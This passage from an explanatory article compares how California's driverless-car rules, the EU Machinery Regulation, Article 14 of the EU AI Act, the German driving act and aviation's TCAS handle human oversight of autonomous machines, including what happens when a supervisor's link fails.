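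Enforcement has improved in some respects. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or require a person in the vehicle. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but according to the California State Assembly, the notices carry no specific penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with them.

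Responsibility is also split between agencies. When Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of the state, San Diego's transit operator objected that Waymo's cars might block buses and trolleys as they had in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August. The commission's staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, but treated the vehicles' safety on public roads as a matter for the DMV.

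### EU machinery: no supervision, no operation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, has a specific rule for "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless quarry loader or a mobile warehouse robot. These machines have a mode in which they perform their essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Separate laws cover road vehicles.

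Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts. The supervisor can only order the machine to start, stop, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working.

The regulation requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A broken link would presumably make the function inactive, since the supervisor could neither receive alerts nor stop the machine. The machine therefore has to stop working when nobody can supervise it, in addition to being able to protect people by itself.

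This doesn't necessarily require an internet connection. A supervisor in a hut at the edge of the quarry could use a local radio network, which may be more reliable than a mobile one. But a farm in a valley without coverage would have to install such a network before an autonomous machine could work there.

The rule has a gap, because the function can be active when the supervisor isn't paying attention. The regulation itself describes the supervision as non-permanent. If the supervisor falls asleep while the console shows a perfect connection, the machine would be allowed to continue. An employer can address this through staffing rules, or a designer could require the supervisor to confirm their presence now and then, but with too many confirmations the supervisor would start clicking out of habit.

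A stricter rule applies when a person drives a mobile machine by remote control. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected confirmation signal doesn't arrive within a time limit, which the manufacturer has to choose. At three metres per second, the machine travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake if the limit is half a second, and 15 metres if the limit is five seconds.

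### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many industries, so its rule on human oversight is more general. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

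As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output, and they must stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

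Article 14 doesn't expressly require a live link, and it doesn't mention a remote supervisor, a response time or a lost connection. In a clinic without internet access, a health worker who can disregard the software's score and order a laboratory test could meet the oversight requirement on site. The deployer would still have to train that person and give them the authority to order the test.

It is less clear whether a provider can rely entirely on a remote overseer, because a person who can't reach a machine can't interrupt it. The provider would struggle to show that oversight remained effective during an outage. It could add a local stop control, or make the machine go to a safe state when the link fails. The act's preamble also mentions built-in limits that the system can't override, which supports a form of advance approval. But a provider could argue from the phrase "as appropriate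 and proportionate" that a short outage doesn't matter for a low-speed machine with good sensors.

Article 14 also covers less than its general wording suggests. The act puts cars and civil aviation in a separate group, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries. As adopted in 2024, the act did apply Article 14 to AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. That would include much of the software that reads X-rays, and insulin pumps whose software counts as AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the separate group too.

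Companies now have more time to prepare for the act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

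The delay was partly due to missing guidance and standards. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. That standard would be a good place to specify how providers should test oversight over an unreliable link, for example by cutting the connection during operation and measuring how long the system takes to reach a safe state.

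### Should a working link be a condition of operation?

The five rules give different answers about who acts, how quickly, and whose instruction prevails:

| Rule | Who decides | Time limit | If the link fails | If instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance in aviation | The pilot, on the advice of TCAS | About 5 seconds | The pilot still follows TCAS | TCAS prevails over the controller |
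| German driving act | The car; a supervisor releases exceptions | No figure | The car reaches a minimal risk condition | The car refuses dangerous manoeuvres; the supervisor can always stop it |
| California's rules | The car or a remote driver; assistants advise | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials | The company must explain how the vehicle stops safely | Remote staff follow first responders |
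| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine; a supervisor can start, stop or make it safe | No figure | The machine must not operate | Protective devices limit what the supervisor can do |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The person the deployer assigns | No figure | Not specified | The person can override the system |

The German act and the Machinery Regulation allow a machine to operate only with a working link, so a person can still stop it when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. Inspectors can test compliance fairly easily by cutting the link. A company that loses business whenever its link fails also has a good reason to pay for a reliable one. Having to stop when the link fails is a small drawback for a quarry loader, which can usually do so without getting in anyone's way.

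The same condition could create a new hazard for a fleet of cars. If a mobile network fails across a district, hundreds of cars may look for somewhere to stop at the same time, perhaps during the emergency that disabled the network. Many could have finished their trips without help. A rule that let each car continue to a suitable parking place, within a limited time and distance, would reduce this hazard. The German act's requirement to stop in the safest possible place may allow cars to continue to some extent, but it sets no distance limit.

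Aviation takes the opposite approach and requires a response that works without the ground. A controller can't reliably resolve a conflict in 36 seconds, and an aircraft would use up that time if it waited for the connection to return. This approach also suits any emergency that is likely to cut the link. But nobody on the ground can correct a bad instruction, so regulators need much stronger evidence that the onboard system works. Aviation has gathered that evidence for TCAS over decades, and TCAS has a narrow task with a few possible instructions. A robotaxi company would find it much harder to prove that its cars can handle every street without help.

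Whether a machine can stop safely also affects whose instruction should prevail. If it can, the law can let either side block a manoeuvre, as the German act does. The supervisor can withhold permission, the car's system can reject the manoeuvre, and if they disagree, the car stays where it is. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop, so the rules have to name in advance one source of instructions that everyone must follow.

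All five rules are weaker when the link works but the person doesn't respond. Legislators could require the machine to treat an unanswered request like a lost link after a fixed time. They could also count long waits for an answer in traffic as reportable stops.
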